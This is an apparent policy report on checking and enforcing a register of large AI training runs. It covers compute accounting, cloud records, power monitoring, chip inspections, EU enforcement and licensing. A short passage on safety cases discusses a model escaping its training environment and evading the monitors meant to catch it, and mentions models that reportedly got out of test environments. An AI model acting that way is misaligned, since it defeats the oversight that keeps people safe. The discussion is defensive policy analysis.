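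These checks are cheap, and the European Commission can already demand most of the documents. The checks would expose mistakes and careless lies. But Erben and colleagues concede that a developer determined to lie could still pass them, because the developer supplies most of the figures.

Cloud companies have better evidence. Many developers rent their chips, and the company that rents them out has to know how many each customer used, and for how long, to send a bill. An authority can multiply these chip-hours by the speed of the chips to get an upper limit on the customer's training compute. The actual amount may be lower because the customer may also have used the chips for experiments or to run finished models.

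Cloud companies may be able to help identify AI training without reading the customer's code. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as power use and network traffic have identified it with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work.

Cloud records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group or depend on each other commercially. They are also hard for a European authority to obtain, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof.

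### Repeating part of the training

An inspector who doesn't want to rely on anybody's records can repeat some of the training. Ansari describes a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. During training, software built into the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. The developer keeps a record of the data it used between snapshots. An inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the earlier snapshot on the same data, and checks that the result is close to the next snapshot.

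The inspector doesn't need to repeat much of the run. If a share f of the intervals is false, the probability that n random checks will find at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the intervals are false, 60 checks would find at least one false interval about 95% of the time. If 1% are false, they would find one about 45% of the time.

Suppose Example AI had saved 10,000 snapshots during its main run of 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Rerunning 60 of the intervals between snapshots would take about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.6% of the run. An authority with 1,000 chips of the same type, running at 40% of peak speed, could finish in 11 days. But each snapshot of 500 billion parameters would need at least a terabyte, so the company would have to store at least 10,000 terabytes. It could save snapshots less often, but then each check would take longer.

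The snapshots are also among the company's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes that the developer and the inspector agree on a neutral cluster where the inspector can run the checks but can't take the model away. Baker, Kulp and colleagues add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that inspectors would need further tests, because a developer might produce a plausible record of training that never took place. Ansari rates the method as needing more research, since nobody has yet shown that it is both secure and efficient enough for the largest runs.

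Even so, repeating a declared run can't rule out other runs on the same chips, just as the nuclear accounts couldn't reveal Iraq's undeclared material.

### Accounting for every chip

Compute accounting is meant to rule them out by matching declared workloads against the total capacity of a set of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the basic argument: after checking what the chips did, the authority should find too few unexplained chip-hours for a prohibited run. For a register, the process might have seven steps:

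1. The authority establishes how many chips the operator has and how fast they are.
2. It multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period, which gives the total chip-hours.
3. The operator declares everything the chips did, including training, experiments, answering users, repairs and idle time.
4. The authority checks a sample of these declarations, for example by repeating some of the work.
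5. It estimates how many chip-hours each declared job should have needed.
6. It subtracts these chip-hours from the total.
7. It calculates whether the remainder would have been enough for a run above the compute threshold.

The cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the operator accounts for them like this:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 15.0 million |
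| Answering users | 4.5 million |
| Experiments | 1.2 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 0.3 million |
| Unexplained | 0.6 million |
| Total | 21.6 million |

At 40% of peak speed, the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, so the authority could be fairly confident that the cluster hadn't been used for an undeclared run above it.

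The same method gives a much weaker result for a bigger cluster. With 100,000 such chips, the total capacity over 90 days is 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the operator explains 95% of its chip use, the remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold, so the authority still can't rule out an undeclared run large enough to require notification. To rule one out, it would have to get the unexplained share down to about 3%, or 0.3% for a million chips.

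California's threshold of 10^26 is easier to enforce in this way, because the unexplained share for 100,000 chips could be as high as 32%. Lowering a compute threshold therefore makes the accounting harder and adds more models to the register.

An unexplained remainder isn't evidence of a secret run. For the larger cluster, 5% could mean that 5,000 chips were running something for the whole 90 days, or that faults left all 100,000 idle for a total of four and a half days. The authority can ask when the unexplained hours occurred and on which chips. Many short gaps across the cluster would be much less suspicious than one group of chips unaccounted for over three months.

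The fifth step causes the most trouble, because legitimate work often takes longer than planned. If Example AI's chips reached only 35% of peak speed instead of the planned 40%, an official who assumed 40% would conclude that an eighth of the capacity was unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Researchers still need good ways to estimate how efficiently a particular cluster should have done a particular job and how much power it should have drawn.

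### What power measurements can add

Training makes chips repeat the same cycle of calculations, so the power they draw tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method for finding this rhythm in the power supply of a whole site, even when the rhythm's speed drifts. They tested it on simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be running only finished models. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators didn't try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

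They also simulated eight ways of hiding a run, and only one defeated the method in five-minute observations. Its strongest form hid the training in up to 73% of them, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding a run also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would create work for an authority. Suppose it monitored 200 sites that had declared no training, and two were training in secret. One round of tests would probably detect both and also raise about two false alarms, so about half of the alarms would be real. Daily tests would raise about two false alarms a day. An alarm should therefore lead to questions or a visit, not directly to a penalty.

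Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports a small laboratory test with a sensor that measures the current a chip draws. He recorded 23.4 hours of the chip idling, training, and running a finished model. A statistical model fitted only to recordings of the permitted activities flagged at least 99.9% of the training periods, including training he had tried to disguise in five ways. The result depends on the first recording being trustworthy, so an inspector would have to supervise that recording.

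These early results come from a simulation and a laboratory, and may not hold in a working data centre. They are more useful at sites that have declared no training, where any sign of it is suspicious. If a developer has registered one run, detecting training doesn't show whether it did a second, so the authority has to go back to accounting for the amount of training.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

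All the methods so far work only for developers and data centres that the authority already knows about. To find the others, it needs to know who has enough chips for a large run. Erben and colleagues suggest two ways to start. Cloud companies could identify customers who rent more than a set amount of compute, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Authorities could also build the database of large clusters mentioned earlier, using public announcements, compulsory reports, and chip companies' sales records.

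Identity checks work best before a customer gets the chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate them as an established method of medium effectiveness for enforcing American export controls. They rate comparing the customer's stated purpose with its normal business as low in effectiveness. This comparison would flag a furniture company that rented 20,000 chips, but not an AI company that did the same without registering its run.

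Sales records are promising because few companies make the necessary parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory used with them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. An authority could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because runs spread over many sites are harder to detect.

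Older chips are more of a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (about 78%) to the companies that owned them, but had located facilities that held only 15%. Of the 4.5 million chips it couldn't trace to a particular company, about 1.1 million were in China's total. The rest belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

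These figures show that an authority starting from public sources would know far more about who owned the chips than about where they were. They don't mean that anybody is hiding millions of chips, because Epoch AI relied largely on public information and looked only for large, visible facilities. A government that could demand sales records and electricity contracts should be able to trace many more of them.

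Satellite images can help locate larger data centres, mainly because of their distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe detection as reliable above about 10 megawatts and uncertain below that. At the speeds used earlier, a site with 10,000 chips could pass the EU's threshold in 29 days and California's in about nine and a half months, so satellites suit California's threshold better than the EU's. Even a clear image would show only that a data centre existed, and an official would still have to find out what it was doing.

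### Checking chips on site

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the chips with an inventory. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but invasive and expensive, and would reserve it for high-risk cases. The operator sends its inventory and floor plan in advance, and inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, the formula for snapshots gives about a 95% chance that a check of 60 would reveal at least one missing chip.

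An inspector needs to start from an accurate list of what is on site. The US agency that enforces export controls has records of what companies shipped, but these usually total past deliveries and don't show what is there today. The agency already requires one group of approved foreign data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year. A register could extend this duty to every large cluster.

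Inspectors also have to check more than labels. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included non-working copies of servers meant to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment works and confirm the identity of the people showing them around.

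Between visits, chips could report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 750 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. These location reports would help an authority keep its list of clusters up to date, but they wouldn't show what the chips were calculating.

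### Methods that help with both problems

An authority can test a finished model and estimate how much compute a developer would normally need to train one that capable. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold. If the model is much better than its declared compute would suggest, the developer may have under-reported, or it may have found a more efficient method. At the central estimate of progress given earlier, a model that needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP two years ago would need only about 6 × 10^24 today. A surprising test result is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but it does little to prove that an entry is false. Testing also can't reveal a model that the company keeps to itself.

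A large run needs engineers, data specialists and people to maintain the cluster, who often know about the model and could tell the authority if its entry is false or missing. The AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but don't know how effective they would be, because this depends on how many people know and how loyal they are to the company.

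The authority is much more likely to learn of a missing run if many people know about it. If 50 employees knew that a run was missing from the register, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the authority would have a 64% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.98^50). If only ten knew, the chance would be 18%. The real chance is probably lower, because colleagues influence one another and may all believe that someone else has reported it.

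Employees can report a missing run only if they know it is missing. If the register is completely confidential, an engineer can't check whether her company has registered the model she is working on. The authority could solve this by letting employees look up their own company's entries, or by publishing the names of registered projects. Either would cost very little and would let many more people check for missing runs.

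Resident evaluators would be outside specialists who work at a company for months at a time. Unlike an inspector on a short visit, they could follow a run from planning to final tests, see which jobs the company had scheduled on its chips, and notice when engineers began to discuss a model that wasn't on the register. They would be most useful for internal models, which people outside the company can't test. But they would see only what their access allowed, and might come to depend on the company's goodwill. The Gujarat trial suggests someone other than the company should choose and pay them.

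Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, and seven included on-site inspectors. However, two of the eight offered no method for finding hidden chips.

### Hardware that signs its own records

Special hardware could reduce the need to trust either the company or the inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor would sign its records with a secret digital key, which the device would erase if anyone opened the case. Combining the records from many chips could then show, for example, that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure.

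Such a device could provide nearly all the information a register needs about the chips that have it. An authority would need another method for chips without it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but admit that early versions may be less secure and may be able to check only simpler rules.

A function built entirely into the AI chip would be harder to retrofit. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand a serious attack, and note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Designers usually can't repair a hardware fault after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

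A less ambitious option is to record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes this as raw evidence that inspectors could later compare with the declared work. The proposal covers only known clusters, so finding undeclared ones would require other methods.

### How ready are the methods?

| Method | What it can show | Access it needs | Readiness |
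|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing compute and energy estimates | Whether the declared figures fit together | The developer's documents | Ready now |
| Cloud records | The most compute a customer could have used | Billing and usage data | Ready now, where the law reaches |
| Chip inventories and inspections | Who has the chips and where | Sales records, serial numbers and entry to sites | Ready now, but slow and costly |
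| Power measurements | Whether a site is training models | Meters at the site or sensors on the chips | Ready for rough estimates; training detection is at an early stage |
| Snapshots and repeated training | Whether declared training took place | Parameters, data and a trusted cluster | Needs research |
| Compute accounting | Whether known chips had time for another run | Chip counts and records of all workloads | A rough version is possible now; a precise one needs research |
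| Secure hardware | How much compute went into a model | New or modified equipment | Needs research and years of installation |
| Whistleblowers | False entries and missing runs | A safe way for staff to report | Ready now; effect unknown |
| Resident evaluators | False entries and missing internal runs | Long-term access to staff and systems | Possible now with access; effect unknown |

The surveys disagree most about secure hardware. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari says the same family of devices still needs basic development. He cites an estimate that counting FLOP on the chip itself would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and then another 4 years before enough chips have the feature. These estimates partly measure different things, since a device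 can pass its tests long before most data centres use it. Both timelines are too slow for a law that takes effect next year.

The surveys also differ on whether power measurements can reveal training. Scher and Thiergart expected training to be difficult to identify from power use if a state was trying to hide it. Ansari considered rough monitoring ready, but complained in April 2026 that no published study had measured the rate of false alarms. Six months later, Kimpson and colleagues used a simulation to produce a first estimate of that rate. Their result is a reason to be more optimistic than the earlier surveys, though a trial at a real site would be much more convincing.

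A third disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already control the chips in known facilities, because inspectors could shut a facility down if every other check failed. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Both can be right, because shutting down a data centre prevents an undeclared run, but no authority would do it to every company with a gap in its accounts.

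### Companies at home and hostile states

Much of this research is about how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. Inspectors have to assume that a government may be helping to hide the run. It may control the electricity company, the courts and the local chip suppliers, and may punish anybody who speaks to an inspector. Baker and colleagues point out that the chance of detecting a violation is then roughly the chance that the weakest part of the system would detect it. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, a state could choose to hide a cluster and would escape detection about 70% of the time.

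A domestic regulator is in a much better position. It can demand documents, question staff under oath if the law allows, and compare the company's account with those of its chip supplier, cloud company and electricity company. These businesses have little reason to lie for a customer. A large AI company also has many employees, some of whom leave for competitors. The regulator only needs to make cheating more trouble than it is worth, which is also the standard Ansari sets for commercial companies.

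This standard isn't very high if registration involves only paperwork, because a company like Example AI would save very little by not filing. The temptation not to file grows if registration brings heavier duties, as does the temptation to stay below a threshold.

Ansari concludes that domestic rules on reporting can work with existing methods, especially cloud records and customer identity checks. That seems right for large discrepancies. A regulator that compared sales records, electricity bills and cloud data would have a good chance of noticing an undeclared run on tens of thousands of chips. It would have much more trouble proving that a company had used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP when it declared 9 × 10^24, because the difference is smaller than the normal error in the estimates.

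A sensible regulator would check the arithmetic in every entry, ask the largest operators for chip inventories and independent records, and choose a few entries at random for a full accounting. The random checks would also show how often entries were wrong among companies that hadn't aroused suspicion. If 2 of 40 randomly chosen entries had serious errors, the best estimate of the serious error rate for the whole register would be 5%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 17%.

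The European Commission is in between these two situations. It can demand documents from foreign developers, but it can't simply send inspectors to data centres in other countries. It could make a deal with the American government to share cloud and inspection records. Scher and Thiergart say research on domestic regulation and less capable adversaries is a priority. An authority that wants to check a register soon would find that research more useful than another plan for catching a hostile state.

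## What could an authority enforce with a register?

Even an accurate and complete register only tells officials about a training run. What they can do next depends on their legal powers. From weakest to strongest, they might use an entry, or the lack of one, to:

1. punish a developer for filing nothing or filing something false
2. open an inquiry
3. attach safety duties to the run or the resulting model
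4. refuse to allow a run, or stop one that has already begun

The EU's AI Act allows the first three, at least for models on the European market. New York and California can fine developers and make them publish safety frameworks. None of the laws described earlier requires a developer to get permission for a training run.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation first, so an odd compute figure in a notice would be enough to justify a request.

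If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the same access that the developer's own employees have, including to the source code, the parameters and the computers that host the model. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so the company can't see which tests they used.

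According to its *Article 93* page, the European Commission can then ask for measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. It can also ask for sales of the model to be restricted, or for the model to be withdrawn or recalled. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there appears to be a violation and a risk of serious damage.

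Article 93 doesn't mention stopping a training run, but the Commission might argue that a pause is a measure to reduce risk. This argument would be most convincing for a model already on sale, because the Commission treats later training as part of the same model's life. It is much weaker for a new model still in the laboratory, because the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. After several models got out of their test environments this summer, legal experts questioned how far the Commission's powers extend, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October.

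The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, including the duty to notify. It can also fine a developer that ignores an inquiry or gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission requests. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including those with rich investors but no sales.

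Fining a developer can take a long time. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and can later ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, and each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests had gone out that week, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received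 them. Mondaq's date of 29 August is therefore too late. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date.

Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv reported that the Commission chose companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. The summaries are public, so the Commission could see who had failed to publish one, but a missing notice is much harder to spot.

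Mätzler says developers of systemic-risk models also received extra questions about their safety duties. The notices under Article 52 may have helped the Commission decide which developers to ask, though it already knew without them that OpenAI trains large models.

The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring any request under Article 91, but according to Euractiv, the European Commission sends a second request and fines the company only if it ignores that one too. The Commission still describes informal dialogue with developers as its "first tool of choice".

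In September, the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. These may have been among the August requests.

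According to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Brussels was not discussing bans that month, and cases usually take months or years. The EU's law on large online platforms is a useful precedent. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect, but the early cases produced no fines in the first year. Lawfare argues that platforms still took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. If AI cases move at the same speed, a developer that fails to notify could replace the model before paying a fine.

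### Would a fine deter anyone?

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, The Paypers reports, though the state hasn't said what it would do about a failure to register. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of a fine, and Illinois's yearly audit gives the state another way to discover violations.

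The expected penalty is the probability of a fine multiplied by its size. The table shows this for a developer with a 50% chance of being fined and compares it with the cost of a training run, $100 million.

| Fine | Amount | Expected penalty | Compared with the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | 0.5% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | 1.5% |
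| EU maximum, with a turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $300 million | 300% |
| One twentieth of that EU maximum | $30 million | $15 million | 15% |

The last row is more realistic for a missing notice, because the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The maximum fine depends heavily on the year's sales. ZDFheute puts OpenAI's maximum at just under €400 million, based on 2025 figures.

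The cost of the run shows how small New York's fines are, but a developer deciding whether to register would compare the expected penalty with what it gains by staying silent. A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if

probability of a fine > gain from not registering ÷ size of the fine

If registration only means paperwork, estimated earlier at about $27,000 for a large developer, a $1 million fine is enough to deter the developer from not registering as long as the chance of paying it is above 2.7%. But if registration leads to a safety review, and the delay would cost the company $20 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would deter it if the chance of paying were above 3.3%, but for a $30 million fine the chance would have to be above 67%.

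State fines of this size are therefore enough to enforce a simple register but not a demanding one. A legislature that adds heavier duties to registration also has to raise the penalty or the chance of detection.

A daily fine would help, because a developer couldn't just pay a fixed amount to stay secret. McKernon and colleagues suggest fining either a daily amount or a share of turnover. New York could get a similar effect by treating each day without registration as a separate violation, which would make the maximum fine $268 million over 90 days. But a court might not accept that reading of the law.

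McKernon and colleagues show that regulators sometimes impose huge fines, such as Pfizer's $2.3 billion fine in 2009, which was 4.6% of its turnover. But Pfizer was fined for promoting drugs for unapproved uses. A regulator would find it much harder to justify a fine of that size for a missing form about a model that had harmed nobody.

### Closing the market to unregistered models

An authority could also enforce a register by making unregistered models hard to sell. McKernon and colleagues prefer this to fining developers. Under their plan, business customers would have to check the register, as Hadfield also proposes, and would be fined if they didn't. They call this "injunctive action", a term that would normally mean a court order.

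McKernon and colleagues would have business customers check that a model is registered, mainly because an authority has only so many staff. They point to the American tax agency, which can enforce the law only as far as its budget and number of auditors allow. If customers have to check, thousands of businesses share the work. American pharmacies already do something similar when they confirm that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug. A phone maker that builds a model into its products would likewise ask the developer to guarantee in the contract that the model is registered. McKernon and colleagues wouldn't pursue ordinary members of the public, and they suggest giving businesses 6 to 12 months to learn the rule.

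A halt in sales could cost a company far more than a fine. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in about $55 million a day, so eleven days without sales would cost it as much as the largest EU fine. An authority might hesitate to stop sales over a late form, especially if hospitals or banks relied on the model. The threat is more believable before a model's release, when there are no customers to disrupt.

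By then, though, the training run is over. An authority could act earlier by requiring cloud companies to check a developer's registration number against the register before renting out enough chips for a large run. The companies could also report customers that used far more chip-hours than they had declared in the register.

A developer could get around this by splitting its order between cloud companies. If it needed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it could rent half the chips from each of two companies, and neither would see a run above the EU's threshold. To catch this, the authority would have to add up the chip-hours from every cloud company and notice when one developer was using several names.

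Developers that own their chips don't need a cloud company. The law could make chip sellers check for registration instead, but chips last for years and a training run takes a few months. A company that was registered when it bought the chips could later use them for a run it never declared.

A gate also doesn't stop a dangerous run that is registered, because McKernon and colleagues' register has no safety standards that would let an authority refuse the run.

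### Permission to train

Fining a developer or barring it from a market won't undo some harms, such as a thief copying a model's parameters during training or the model breaking into another company's computers. This is the main argument for requiring permission before a run starts or while it continues.

A developer could ask for permission by submitting a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't harm anyone outside the company. The developer would give evidence that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice any attempt to do so, and that somebody would stop the run in time.

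Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting past the barriers during a run, and the monitors would miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.1%. But a model skilled enough to break out may also be skilled at avoiding the monitors, and the chance could then be close to 1%. A good reviewer would spend much of the review examining whether the safeguards could fail together.

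OpenAI now supports something like this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It sees full safety cases as a goal and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines"), an article by 卜 on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically.

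OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also says that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and admits that its new requirements slow releases.

OpenAI's managers hold these vetoes, and their company has a strong commercial interest in finishing the model. A law could give a public authority a similar veto. The developer would attach its safety case to the first entry in the register, outside experts would look for weaknesses in it, and the authority could allow the run on conditions. It would check compliance at each update and order a pause if the developer broke the conditions.

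A full licence would make the developer wait until the authority replied. A milder rule would let the run begin unless the authority objected within, say, 21 days. Example AI filed its entry on 8 January for a run that started on 1 February, so officials would have had until 29 January to object. Under this rule, a backlog at the authority wouldn't hold up every run, but an overworked authority could let a dangerous run begin because nobody had read the safety case.

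### Objections to licensing, and replies

Licensing could be expensive if it caused delay. At the prices used earlier, Example AI's chips would cost about $480,000 a day during the main run, so leaving them idle for four weeks would cost about $13.5 million. In practice, the company would find other work for the chips and would worry more about losing four weeks to its rivals. Holding the review during the notice period avoids most of this delay. If every large developer faces the same review, none falls behind its rivals by being careful. OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Under its proposal, developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before they passed agreed thresholds, though OpenAI hasn't said exactly where the first threshold should be or how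 to pass the check.

A regulator may also lack the expertise to judge a safety case. Only 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told ZDFheute that the office's responsible unit needs many more people and much more technical knowledge.

An authority wouldn't need many reviewers if only runs near the frontier required permission. If there were 16 such runs a year and each took ten people four weeks to review, that would be 640 person-weeks of work, or about 14 full-time staff. Finding 14 people with the right skills is harder. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. McKernon and colleagues expect officials to gain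 expertise by running a register, which is a reason to start with one even if the government plans to license runs later.

Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will do, and more staff wouldn't change that. An authority could avoid relying on such predictions by setting conditions that inspectors can check. For example, it could forbid internet access during training and require the developer to answer serious alerts within an hour. These conditions wouldn't prove that a run was safe, but officials would have clear grounds for stopping a run that broke them.

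Licensing might also help the largest companies keep competitors out. Those companies can afford long safety cases and may write the standards that everyone else has to meet. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A high compute threshold would spare most small developers, but it wouldn't protect a well-funded newcomer from rules its rivals designed. The authority should therefore set the standards itself and publish its reasons for refusing a run, even though many qualified advisers will have worked for the leading companies.

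If one country requires permission to train a model, developers may train in another. The EU can partly deal with this because its powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that trains abroad can still lose the European market, though this won't deter a company that only wants to use the model in-house outside the EU. OpenAI has called for international standards to avoid a patchwork of national rules, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, but common standards would prevent a dangerous run only if some authority in the host country could stop it.

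The US government is the hardest obstacle, because many of the leading developers are American and it relies on voluntary reviews and has refused to introduce mandatory licensing. Europe can't easily make up for this. According to ZDFheute, the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access to important models, partly because the US had temporarily blocked their export, and an EU official admitted that dependence on the US affects how the EU enforces its rules.

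Some American companies now want more regulation than their government does. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He didn't ask for a licence for each training run, and Congress would have to pass a law in any case.

Under SB 53, California can already fine a large developer up to $1 million for not following its published safety framework. If OpenAI's framework barred any frontier run from continuing without an approved safety case, the state could fine OpenAI for ignoring that rule. This would be weaker than a veto, because OpenAI could rewrite the framework and the fine would be tiny compared with the cost of a large run.

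## Has any AI register been shown to reduce harm, and how could one be tested?

No published study appears to have measured whether an AI register reduces harm. Researchers have mostly studied registers of software that public bodies use, looking at what organisations enter, what they leave out and who finds the entries useful. They haven't studied a register of training runs, because no country keeps one.

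### What studies of existing registers have found

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers of algorithms in 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that both left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The paper reviews the European research and concludes that registers help organisations manage their own systems more than they help outsiders hold anyone to account.

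Much of the evidence comes from the Netherlands, whose national register lists over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 public bodies, according to the government website Digital Government. Nieuwenhuizen (2025) reports in *Algorithm Registers* that watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the register useful. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing when she studied them, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. But she calls the register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" that may benefit the public bodies themselves, because civil servants who fill in an entry have to ask whether they can justify the system, what its legal basis is and how they are managing the risks.

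The Dutch consumer and competition regulator describes a similar benefit in Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026). It has registered 15 algorithms and says this helped it see which ones it uses and why. This is the most encouraging evidence on any AI register, but it comes from officials describing their own work. Nobody has compared bodies that registered their algorithms with similar bodies that didn't, or counted the algorithms that officials fixed or dropped as a result.

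Publishing more of the paperwork might not help outsiders much either. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a Dutch municipality, found the register entries too abstract to mean much to people outside the municipality. The researchers then obtained the municipality's fuller internal assessment, which had little detail on critical points such as evaluation.

Canada released a federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that the government used 86% of the systems internally. The entries described the technology but included little about the judgement, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to use it. Das and colleagues warn that such a register could become a "performative compliance exercise". They studied the entries rather than the systems, so they can't say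 whether any system hurt anyone.

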